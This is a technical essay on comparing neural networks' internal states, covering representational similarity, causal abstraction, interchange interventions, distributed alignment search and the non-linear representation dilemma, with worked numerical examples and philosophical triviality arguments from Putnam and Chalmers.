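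A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output shows why noise in the weights matters. To output its input unchanged, the network needs weights w₁ and w₂ that multiply to 1, such as 1 and 1, or 2 and ½. If the input is off by a small amount e, the output is off by w₂w₁e, which is e in both cases. Noise in the input therefore gives no reason to prefer either pair.

Now suppose the input is exactly 1 and each weight varies randomly and independently, with variance s. The average squared error is (w₁² + w₂²)s + s². With weights of 1 and 1 this is 2s + s², but with weights of 2 and ½ it is 4.25s + s², because the large weight magnifies the noise in the other. The error is smallest when the two weights are equal in size.

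Braun and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Noise in the inputs adds an error proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², so the networks it affects least are the least-squares solutions, whose hidden states can have almost any geometry. If the noise in each layer is suitably scaled, noise in the weights adds an error that depends on ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖², so the networks it affects least are the minimum representation-norm solutions, whose hidden states have a fixed geometry.

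For the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), the sum ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² is 5 for the copying network and 12.5 for the rescaled one. The smallest possible value for any network that outputs 1 and 2 is 2√5, or about 4.47. Every network that achieves this minimum has hidden states with inner products [[0.45, 0.89], [0.89, 1.79]]. These are proportional to the products of the outputs, [[1, 2], [2, 4]], so the task determines the geometry of the hidden states in these networks.

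Braun and colleagues showed that a network can have the lowest possible error on new examples and still have almost any geometry in its hidden layers.

They also simulated comparisons of such networks by researchers who don't know which family each network belongs to. Linear prediction scores depended more on the family than on whether two networks computed the same function. A least-squares solution could predict the hidden states of a network with a different function quite well, because the least-squares solution's hidden layer carried information that its own task did not need. Scores were lowest when the network to be predicted carried such extra information and the other did not, even if both computed the same function. RSA scores that involved least-squares solutions fluctuated unpredictably as the weights drifted, even though the outputs stayed the same. RSA scores were stable between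 networks whose geometry was fixed, though a minimum representation-norm solution and a minimum weight-norm solution for the same function did not match perfectly.

These proofs cover only linear networks with one hidden layer. For a network that replaces negative sums with zero, Braun and colleagues used changes known to preserve its outputs, such as multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, adding a unit that has no effect on the output, or duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. In networks with 1,024 hidden units that recognized handwritten digits, such changes altered the hidden geometry but not the outputs. When the researchers added noise to the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals, though those with duplicated units lost less because the noise in the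 copies partly averaged out.

These results do not show that ordinary networks have arbitrary geometries. Training is often biased towards small weights, especially when the initial weights are small, and Braun and colleagues suggest that this could explain why different networks develop similar hidden states. If so, similar geometry is evidence about which solutions training tends to reach, as well as about the function the networks compute.

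### Two definitions of functional similarity

Braun and colleagues concluded that networks can be similar in representation without being similar in function. In January 2026, Almudévar and Ortega concluded in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. The two results are compatible, though they seem opposed, because the papers define representational and functional similarity differently.

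For Braun and colleagues, two networks have the same function if they give the same outputs. Almudévar and Ortega compare hidden states by the information they contain about a task. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the hidden states of two networks, and Y the right answer. The states are functionally similar for that task if

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = 0 and I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

Under the first equation, someone who already knows Z₁ learns nothing more about the answer, Y, from Z₂. Under the second, the reverse holds. The networks need not give the same answers. The states are representationally similar if the same two equations hold with the whole input, X, in place of Y.

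If the right answer depends only on the input, two states with the same information about the input must have the same information about the answer. But states with the same information about the answer can differ in their information about the input, because two networks can keep everything relevant to a task and discard different irrelevant details. For the same reason, states that are similar on a detailed task are also similar on a coarser version of it. For example, if two states contain the same information about a dog's breed, they contain the same information about whether it is a terrier.

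| Networks | Braun and colleagues | Almudévar and Ortega, with no limit on how someone extracts information |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and rescaled | same function, different representation | similar in both senses |
| Copying and subtracting | same representation, different function | similar in both senses |

Almudévar and Ortega also give a version that counts only *usable* information, which is the amount by which a state improves the predictions of the best predictor from a chosen family, such as all linear ones. For example, suppose one hidden layer stores two digits, each 0 or 1, and another stores only whether the two digits differ. Both layers contain enough information to determine whether the digits differ, but no linear formula can calculate this from the two digits. On this account, the extra loss from stitching measures the usable information that the receiver's own hidden states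 have and the source's lack. A full comparison therefore needs stitching in both directions, since one layer may contain all the usable information in another and more.

Whether two states are similar then depends on which family of formulas we allow. With any linear formula, we can reconstruct the rescaled network's hidden states perfectly from the copying network's, but if we may only shift, rotate, reflect and enlarge the copying network's states, the best reconstruction explains about 80% of the variation. Allowing more kinds of formula never lowers the score. The guarantee still holds for a limited family, as long as applying two of its formulas in succession is equivalent to applying another formula in the family.

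Almudévar and Ortega tested these claims on 58 image networks, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. As representational similarity approached 1, nearly all the stitched networks kept more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy, but so did many with low representational similarity. In networks without convolutions, CKA and RSA closely tracked how well one layer could be reconstructed from another by rotating and enlarging it (R² of 0.94 and 0.91). The experiments compared only networks of the same general type and did not include language models.

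The guarantee applies only to perfect similarity. A score slightly below 1 can hide a serious loss, as in the network whose small but essential second unit was random. For imperfect matches, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the kind of comparison behind CKA, to set an upper limit on the error after stitching.

Neither definition of functional similarity requires two states to have the same causal role. Comparing outputs leaves out the hidden states, and comparing information leaves out how each network uses it. The copying and subtracting networks contain the same information, but raising the second hidden activation by 1 raises one network's output by 1 and lowers the other's by 1.

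## How can one test whether a network state plays a given causal role?

A state's causal role includes what it would do in situations that have not come up, so recording a network's activations is not enough to establish that role. A researcher has to change the state and see what follows, just as the mechanic could push the drinks machine's lever up by hand.

To test whether a network state plays a given causal role, researchers write down a simple algorithm for a task and pick out activations that might correspond to its internal steps. They then change those activations and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, defines precisely what it means for a network state to have the same causal role as a step in an algorithm.

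### What has to match

A causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule that calculates its value from the values of others. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) defines an intervention as setting some variables to chosen values while leaving the rules for all the others unchanged. A neural network is a causal model with a variable for each unit.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) takes its example from psychology. A child or an animal sees two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair are either the same or different, and the task is to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The correct answer is "yes" for two circles followed by two stars, and also for a circle and a square followed by a star and a cross. It is "no" for two circles followed by a star and a cross. Humans and chimpanzees can do this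 task, but pigeons have not succeeded.

If each object is a 0 or a 1, an obvious algorithm has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, and three steps:

- B₁ is "same" if A₁ equals A₂, and otherwise "different".
- B₂ is "same" if A₃ equals A₄, and otherwise "different".
- C is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ match, and otherwise "no".

For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), B₁ is "same", B₂ is "different" and C is "no". If we set B₁ to "different" by hand, C becomes "yes", even though the first two inputs still match.

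Let L be a network and H a simpler model such as this one. We need a function τ that translates activations into values of H's variables, and a function ω that translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that has a translation,

τ(result of running L with i) = result of running H with ω(i)

If we intervene on the network and translate the outcome into the algorithm's terms, we must get the same result as if we translate the intervention and then run the algorithm. If we intervene only on the inputs, this condition requires only that we can read the algorithm's steps off the activations. Intervening on internal states as well rules out activations that accompany a step but don't have its effects.

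This applies Lewis's method, with the algorithm in place of the theory T and the activations that satisfy the condition as realizers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) expresses the same idea by treating a causal structure as determined by which statements about the effects of interventions are true.

### A network that compares pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand for the task with two pairs. Its first hidden layer has four units, which calculate x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃ and replace negative results with zero. Let a be the sum of the first two activations and b the sum of the last two. When each input is 0 or 1, a is 0 if x₁ and x₂ match and 1 if they differ, and b is 0 or 1 in the same way for x₃ and x₄.

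The second hidden layer computes a − b, b − a, a and b, again replacing negative results with zero. The output unit multiplies these four activations by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 respectively, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. An output of 0 means "yes", and anything above 0 means "no".

| First pair | Second pair | a | b | Total | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
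| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

The answers are all correct, but a network could give them without following the algorithm. Suppose that the first two units of the first hidden layer correspond to B₁, with equal activations meaning "same", and that the other two correspond to B₂ in the same way. We can test this hypothesis with an interchange intervention. We run the network on one input, the base, but replace some of its activations with those it produces on another input, the source.

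| | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: (1, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | no |
| Source: (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | no |
| Base with the source's first two activations | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | yes |

The algorithm predicts this change. The source's first pair differ, so B₁ becomes "different". B₂ was already "different", so the answer should be "yes". The network's output was "no" for both original inputs, so the "yes" cannot be a finished answer copied from one run to the other. The prediction is right for all 256 combinations of a base and a source from the sixteen possible inputs, because the later layers depend on the first pair only through a.

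The match leaves out much of what happens in the network. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), any such alignment can be broken down into three operations. The first ignores some variables, here the whole second hidden layer. The second merges several variables into one, as B₁ merges two units. The third merges values, so that the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as "different", even though they also record which input was larger. That detail doesn't affect the answer, because the next layer adds the two activations. *Causal Abstraction* compares the merging of values to Yablo's pigeon, which would peck at any shade of red.

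Some interventions would break the match. If we set the first two units to 1 each, they are equal, so our rule counts them as "same", but a is now 2. If the second pair match, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the network answers "no", where the algorithm would answer "yes". No input can produce these activations, since x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both be positive. The definition that Geiger, Harding and Icard use therefore excludes them, because it covers only values that some input produces. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a perfect score on interchange interventions as a sign that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models, which is true only if "possible" excludes cases like this one. The restriction is reasonable for studying how the network normally solves the task, but an engineer worried about faulty units would need a wider range of interventions.

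### Rotating the hidden layer first

Networks that learn a task by training rarely divide the work so neatly among their units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. The obvious algorithm stores each input separately and then checks both. The network has two hidden units:

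h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero, which happens only for the input (1, 1). Suppose h₁ corresponds to the first input. If we take the value of h₁ from a run on the source (1, 1) and put it into a run on the base (0, 1), the algorithm has a 1 in both places and predicts "true", but the network answers "false".

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
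|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source: (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base with the source's h₁ | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base with the source's y₁ | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The last row uses different coordinates. The hidden layer holds the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both. Rotating the layer back gives y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, which equals the first input, and y₂ = 0.94h₂ − 0.34h₁, which equals the second. If we copy y₁ from the source, keep y₂ from the base and rotate the result forward again, the network answers "true", as the algorithm predicts. In these coordinates the prediction is right for every base and source.

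Here we could calculate the rotation from the weights. For a trained network, Geiger, Wu and colleagues find it by a method called distributed alignment search:

1. The researchers choose a hidden layer and decide how many of its dimensions to assign to each variable in the algorithm. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, any dimensions left over hold activity that the algorithm does not need.
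2. They choose many bases and sources, and use the algorithm to work out what the answer should be after each swap.
3. They rotate the hidden states of the base and the source, copy the dimensions for one or more variables from the source to the base, rotate the result back and let the network finish its calculation.
4. They adjust the rotation in small steps so that the network's answers agree more often with the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

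The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks that had learned the task with two pairs. Each object was a list of random numbers, and the networks answered perfectly even for objects that were not in the training data. In a network with 16 units in each hidden layer, the best rotation of the first hidden layer gave an accuracy of 1.00 for the algorithm with B₁ and B₂. Without a rotation, the best match from a search through groups of neighbouring units scored 0.60, and the unrotated alignment closest to a learned one scored 0.73. Guessing would score about 0.50. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite this result as an example of a trained network that implements the algorithm only under a new description of its hidden layer.

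The researchers also tried an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the final step. It solves the task equally well, so comparing outputs could not have distinguished it from the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, but its accuracy was never much above chance. In the third hidden layer, even the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ scored only about 0.50, presumably because the network had already combined the two relations into an answer.

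### How much does a high score establish?

Perfect scores are unusual for networks that do complicated tasks, so researchers normally have to interpret an imperfect one. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which interventions to test, and the choice can change the score considerably. In the network that checks for two 1s, copying the unrotated h₁ gives the right answer for 15 of the 16 combinations of base and source, or 94%. But a network that always answered "false" would score 12/16. If we count only the four swaps that should change the base's answer, h₁ succeeds in three, or 75%. We therefore learn little from a score of 94% unless we know how many of the swaps were hard to get right.

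The search for a rotation can also exploit chance patterns in a network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested this on networks with random weights, which answered no better than chance. The search could not raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16 numbers in the input. They take this as reassurance that the method cannot create new behaviour from random structure. The result is also a reason for caution about very wide layers, especially since they report accuracy on the same data they used to learn the rotation.

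Even a perfect score can leave it unclear what a state is. In a second experiment, the same team studied BERT, an early language model, on the task of judging whether one sentence makes another true when the two differ by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" makes it true that he is talking to someone in a car, but "The people are not playing sitars" does not make it true that they are not playing instruments. A simple algorithm for this task checks whether the differing word in the first sentence implies its counterpart in the second, then reverses the result if the sentences contain a negation. With a suitable rotation, one of BERT's layers matched this algorithm perfectly.

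The researchers then searched within the dimensions that seemed to represent the relation between the words, and found that they could copy the identity of one word separately with an accuracy of up to 0.98. BERT was storing the two words side by side, and copying both words has the same effect as copying the relation between them. The same search within the dimensions for B₁ in the networks trained on pairs gave an accuracy of about 0.51, so those networks did seem to store the relation itself. At the original algorithm's level of detail, BERT's state has the causal role of "the first word implies the second". One has to test an algorithm with more variables to find that the state consists of two parts with their own roles.

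The result also depends on which redescriptions of a network we allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that works out the final answer to the pairs task in one step. It also records whether the first pair match, but nothing in the circuit uses this record. We can still calculate B₂ from the record and the answer. For example, if the first pair match and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. Under this description, the circuit has a B₁ and a B₂. To set B₁ to "different", an experimenter has to change the record and replace the rule for the answer with one that gives "yes" exactly when the second pair differ. If such interventions are allowed, the circuit meets the condition for causal abstraction.

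Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they doubt that the algorithm explains what the circuit does. Their doubt is justified, because the circuit has no connection between B₁ and the answer, so the experimenter has to supply one. With a rotation, the experimenter only changes activations, and the network's own weights determine the effect on the output. Some limit on redescriptions is essential in any case. A theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) implies that without one, almost any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

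### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

These tests compare a network with an algorithm that someone has written down, so they can compare two networks only indirectly, by matching both to the same algorithm. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) combines distributed alignment search with stitching to compare them directly. For each network, it learns an alignment map, a reversible function such as a rotation that re-describes the network's hidden states. It then copies part of one network's re-described state into the other network and checks the effect on behaviour. Ordinary stitching passes on a whole layer, whereas this method can replace one variable and leave the rest of the state unchanged. To test a particular variable, researchers still need to specify it.

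*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, March 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without describing the algorithm. Sun and Toneva call this relation interpretive equivalence. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all the networks that implement an algorithm, so they sample some by altering parts of a network that make no difference to how it does a task. Each alteration should produce a new network that still uses the same algorithm.

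Each round of their procedure draws two variants of the first network and two of the second. It then makes two comparisons:

- Is one variant of the first network at least as close to its sibling as to a variant of the second network?
- Is one variant of the second network at least as close to its sibling as to a variant of the first?

To measure closeness, Sun and Toneva use linear prediction in both directions. If both networks use the same algorithm, a variant should be no closer to its siblings than to the other network's variants, and the answers should be "yes" about half the time. If they use different algorithms, the answers should nearly always be "yes". After n rounds with s answers of "yes", the score, called congruence, is

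1 − |s/n − 1|

In ten rounds there are twenty comparisons. Ten answers of "yes" give a congruence of 1, sixteen give 0.4 and twenty give 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried the procedure on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand and converted them into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Four sort the list first, and one of these then checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for repeats without sorting. One replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any count occurs twice. The list 3, 1, 2 becomes 2, 0, 1, which has no repeats.

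For each solution they produced 100 variants, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. They trained each variant so that interventions on it would have the same effects as interventions on the original. Their standard for counting two algorithms as the same was therefore causal abstraction. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

Congruence was high between networks with the same solution. It averaged 0.43 among sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and non-sorting solutions. The intermediate figure of 0.43 is plausible because the sorting solutions share their first step but differ in what they do next. These results are good evidence that the score can detect a shared algorithm across networks of very different sizes, at least when researchers have trained the variants to preserve that algorithm.

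The second test used two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had identified the circuits for this task, meaning the parts of each model that produce the answer, and found that two sizes of GPT-2 share one circuit and the Pythia models share a different one. To make variants, Sun and Toneva replaced the outputs of components outside the circuit with their outputs for a sentence with the two names swapped. They made ten variants of each model and compared hidden states on 200 sentences. Average congruence was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them.

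These figures agree with the earlier studies, and if they are reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion parameters. But models in the same family share their training data and general design, which might make their hidden states similar whatever algorithm they use. The test included only two families, so it cannot determine whether the similarity comes from a shared algorithm or from these other factors. Two of the smaller Pythia models were also unexpectedly congruent with GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only suggest a reason. A stronger test would include models from one family that solve the task differently, or models from separate families that solve it the same way.

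In a third experiment, they compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. Congruence was 0.48 over all words and punctuation marks, and higher for closing brackets and the marks that end a sentence, which depend heavily on grammar. The overall score is slightly higher than the average among the sorting solutions, although hardly anyone would say that predicting words and labelling them are the same algorithm. Scores near the middle of the scale are therefore hard to interpret without a comparison from the same experiment.

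### What the comparison takes for granted

Sun and Toneva use interventions to create the variants, but the final comparison only measures how similar their hidden states are. It never checks whether a state in one network would have the right effects in the other. They prove bounds that connect the two kinds of comparison. Let d be the distance between two algorithms, measured by how far an implementation of one can be from the nearest implementation of the other. Let D be the linear distance between the two networks' hidden states, and let κ₁ and κ₂ be the greatest distances between two implementations of the same algorithm. Then

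d ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + D + e

where e collects several errors of approximation, including any difference between the networks' outputs. When an algorithm has very varied implementations, κ₁ or κ₂ is large, and even a small D proves little. A second bound works in the other direction. If D is large compared with the errors, the algorithms must differ, although by how much depends on how sensitive the hidden states are to small changes in the circuit.

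Both bounds assume that hidden states encode the relevant information linearly. If one network stores a quantity as a single activation and another stores it as an angle on a circle, a linear formula would reconstruct one from the other badly, and their congruence could be low even if both networks follow the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva chose a linear measure because there is evidence that language models encode many concepts linearly, and because it takes little compute. For more complicated encodings, they suggest converting the hidden states into another form before comparing them, but this requires knowing which form to use.

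The procedure also requires some knowledge of the circuit. Sun and Toneva must identify parts that make no difference to the task, though they do not need the smallest possible circuit, which is very hard to find. If they mistakenly alter a part that matters, the variant may no longer use the original algorithm. For GPT-2 and Pythia they relied on circuits that other researchers had found, so the comparison depended on earlier work on how the models operate, even though it did not require a description of the algorithm.

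Finally, the question has to specify a level of detail, as it did for the two-state and four-state drinks machines. Sun and Toneva prove that if any level is allowed, two networks with the same outputs always share an algorithm, because both fit a description that mentions only inputs and outputs. In their procedure, researchers set the level by choosing which parts of a network to alter. Altering only parts that have no effect produces a narrow family of variants, which reveals even minor differences between two networks. If researchers also replace whole steps with others that do the same job, the family widens and more pairs of networks count as equivalent.

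## Does every system implement every computation?

To test for a causal role, researchers need a mapping from the states of a brain, machine or network to the states of an algorithm. Some philosophers have argued that, with enough freedom in choosing this mapping, researchers could count any system as implementing any computation. Putnam, who had founded machine functionalism but had since rejected it, made this argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in its molecules' movements had the same structure as the program.

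### A rock that runs a traffic light

A simple traffic-light controller has three states, red, green and amber, and moves to the next one every minute. A rock in the morning sun warms by a tenth of a degree every minute.

| Minute | Temperature of the rock | State of the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | red |
| 2 | 15.1 | green |
| 3 | 15.2 | amber |
| 4 | 15.3 | red |
| 5 | 15.4 | green |
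| 6 | 15.5 | amber |

We can define "red" as 15.0 or 15.3 degrees, "green" as 15.1 or 15.4, and "amber" as 15.2 or 15.5. The rock then goes through the same states as the controller for these six minutes. The transitions are also causal, because the sun and the rock's temperature at one minute together produce its temperature at the next. If we group the temperatures differently, the same rock runs a program that alternates between two states, or one that stops after three steps.

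Putnam argued that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice during such a period, because outside influences on it keep changing. We can therefore match its successive states to those of any program that runs without input. If the program repeats a state, we join the object's corresponding states with "or". Newman had used a similar trick when he gave four objects a circular structure by listing pairs.

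Requiring particular inputs and outputs limits the argument, since a rock doesn't print a letter when someone presses a key. But Putnam thought that anything with the right inputs and outputs would have every inner organization that could produce them. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, quote his conclusion that functionalism, if correct, would imply behaviourism. If he was right, functionalists would lose the main advantage they claimed over behaviourists, which was that their theory took account of relations among inner states.

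### What would have happened

Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that a program also specifies what would happen in circumstances that never arise. Suppose the controller has a button that keeps a red light red for another minute, and let a tap on the rock stand for pressing it. Nobody tapped the rock in the fourth minute, but if someone had, the rock would still have warmed to 15.4 degrees, which counts as green, whereas the controller would have stayed red if its button had been pressed. If a cloud had covered the sun, the rock might have cooled from 15.3 degrees to 15.2, which counts as going from red to amber, and the controller never does that.

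This requirement excludes the rock, but Chalmers saw that an object with a reliable clock and a record of its inputs could still meet it. Suppose we attach a tape that records, minute by minute, whether anyone taps the rock. Each possible record determines which state the controller would be in, so we can group the records by that state. For example, three minutes without a tap count as red, and so does one minute with a tap. The tape then enters the right state for every possible sequence of taps, although it only stores them.

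Chalmers therefore proposed a different kind of program, the combinatorial state automaton. Like his account of functional organization, it describes a system component by component, so its state is a list of values, one for each component. To implement it, a system needs a separate physical part for each component, and these parts must affect one another as the automaton's rules require.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) describes a small machine that shows why it helps to test an implementation by changing its internal states as well as its inputs. The machine has two cells, x and y, and an input u, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if the old x differs from u and 0 if they match. The output is x. We could try to implement this machine with two tapes that both record every input, grouping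 the first tape's records by the value x should have and the second tape's by the value y should have. The tapes pass any test that varies only the inputs. But if someone replaces the first tape's record with one that stands for a different x, the next value of y should change, and it doesn't, because nothing connects the second tape to the first.

The number of conditions also rises quickly. A machine with ten such cells has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and each cell must take the right next value after every state. That makes 10,240 conditions for each input, and an arbitrary object is very unlikely to meet them all. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard causal abstraction as a more precise account of the match Chalmers had in mind.

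The reply raises a problem for anyone who thinks that computation produces experience. Campero and colleagues list the objection that a computation depends on what would have happened, whereas experience seems to depend only on what does happen. Tim Maudlin developed this objection in 1989 with a machine whose spare parts would handle inputs that never arrive. If we disconnect the spare parts, the machine no longer implements the same computation, but everything that happens inside it stays the same. It would be strange if disconnecting them ended an experience. The objection is much weaker against functionalist definitions of states such as belief, because a causal role already includes what a state would do in other circumstances.

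Peter Godfrey-Smith reviewed these arguments in "Triviality Arguments against Functionalism" (2009) and concluded that functionalists can resist them, but only by revising the popular view that functional descriptions are independent of physical ones. In the rock example, the temperatures 15.0 and 15.3 have nothing in common that 15.1 lacks, except that they are on our list. To exclude such groupings, a functionalist has to restrict which physical states can count as one state, and physical similarity is the obvious standard. She can still hold that different physical states realize pain in humans and Martians, but she can no longer say that a single system's physical details are irrelevant to which functional states it has.

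### A theorem about neural networks

Chalmers required a separate physical part for each component. Researchers who rotate a hidden layer before looking for an algorithm's variables drop this requirement, because each rotated coordinate mixes the activations of many units. But if rotations are acceptable, it is unclear why other reversible functions would not be.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter, Julian Minder and colleagues prove that if any reversible function may serve as the alignment map, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Their result is stronger than Putnam's, because the match survives interventions as well as changes of input. They make five assumptions:

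- The possible inputs can be numbered, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, and for every possible answer, some hidden state makes the rest of the network give that answer.
- The network is large enough to match each of the algorithm's steps to a different unit, in the right order, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
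- The network gives the right answer to every input.

We can illustrate the proof with a network that computes whether two switches are both on. We number the four possible inputs and choose an alignment map that sets each of two coordinates to the input's number.

| Switches | Re-described hidden state | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| off, off | (1, 1) | no |
| off, on | (2, 2) | no |
| on, off | (3, 3) | no |
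| on, on | (4, 4) | yes |

Suppose one algorithm stores the position of the first switch and then checks the second. We assign its stored variable to the first coordinate. To test the match, we run the network with the switches at "off, on" but copy the first coordinate from a run with "on, off". The result is (3, 2). In the algorithm, the copied value sets the first switch to on and the original input sets the second to on, so the algorithm predicts "yes".

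No input produces (3, 2), so we are still free to decide which hidden state it stands for. We choose one that makes the rest of the network answer "yes". We can choose a suitable hidden state for each of the twelve mixed pairs like this one.

Another algorithm computes the final answer immediately and stores it. When we copy the first coordinate from "on, off", this algorithm predicts "no", so we let (3, 2) stand for a hidden state that leads to "no". The network now implements this algorithm instead, although none of its weights have changed.

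The general proof applies the same idea one layer at a time. A single coordinate can identify the whole hidden state because there are only countably many inputs, fewer than there are real numbers. For each answer, there are more suitable hidden states than mixed combinations, so each combination can be assigned a different state, which keeps the map reversible. The leftover units carry the information that later steps need.

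The map itself contains the algorithm's answer for every combination, much as our list of temperatures contained the controller's timetable, so the network only has to be able to produce each possible answer. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting and point out that it does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

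Sutter and colleagues therefore also tried to learn the maps. They first returned to the task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, using networks with 16 units in each hidden layer. They compared three kinds of alignment map: one that leaves the units as they are, a rotation or reflection, and a non-linear map, which was a reversible neural network.

With a rotation or reflection, the algorithm that stores both relations again matched the third hidden layer much less closely than the earlier layers. With the non-linear map, it matched every layer almost perfectly, so the results no longer gave evidence of where the network combines the two relations. In a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80%.

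With all three kinds of map, an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 50%, about the same as guessing. Further experiments suggested that the hidden states did contain the first object's identity, but that the non-linear map was too small to use it. The result is consistent with the theorem, but it shows that a map can exist in theory and still be hard to learn.

The second task used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, which had to name the recipient in sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink. The algorithm stores whether the first-named or the second-named person is the giver, then picks the other one. After training, only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters could do the task. Yet with a non-linear map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size almost perfectly. The smallest models matched it less well after training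 than before.

These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained network does not, and no alignment map can correct its ordinary answers, because re-describing a hidden state and converting it straight back leaves it unchanged. The map affects only runs in which an experimenter swaps something. An untrained Pythia model therefore fails the definition of causal abstraction even if it scores 100% on swaps. The experiments show only that a high score is poor evidence that a network implements an algorithm. Researchers can exclude such cases by also checking the network's ordinary accuracy, but that won't help them choose between two algorithms for a network that does solve the task.

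### Which maps should count?

A simple remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues agree that the theorem does not apply to these. A rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 adjustable numbers, too few to list the answer for every combination. The restriction is less effective for larger layers, since a rotation of 1,024 coordinates has more than 500,000 adjustable numbers. In the Pythia experiments, accuracy with linear maps roughly followed the model's own success at the task but was sometimes higher, so even a linear map may contribute part of the solution.

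Linear maps can also miss real structure. They fail if two variables are mixed in a way that only a non-linear function can separate. They can still handle some curved arrangements. Other researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and a rotation can isolate the plane that contains a circle. Researchers who allow only linear maps also cannot use the results as independent evidence that networks encode information linearly. The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss what a network does, but unrestricted maps can find any algorithm in it.

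Another possibility is to penalize complicated maps. At the 410-million-parameter model's first training steps, only maps with several layers matched the algorithm well. As training went on, maps with one or two layers became sufficient, so we can learn something about the network from how complex a map it requires. But nobody has found a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy. Probing, an earlier method, led to the same dispute. A probe is a small model trained to read a variable from another network's activations, and a powerful probe may learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it there. Researchers proposed several corrections, including measuring how well a probe can memorize arbitrary labels, but Sutter and colleagues report that these never settled the question. A practical compromise is to compare each score with that of an untrained network under the same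 kind of map, and to trust only the difference.

A third remedy is to require success on new inputs, which resembles Chalmers's demand for correct behaviour in situations that didn't occur. The maps in the Pythia experiments worked on sentences outside the training data if the names were familiar, but their accuracy was low when all the names were new. This is good evidence that the maps had learned something about particular names instead of a general way to find the recipient. Researchers should therefore test maps on inputs that differ from the training data in every respect the algorithm is supposed to ignore.

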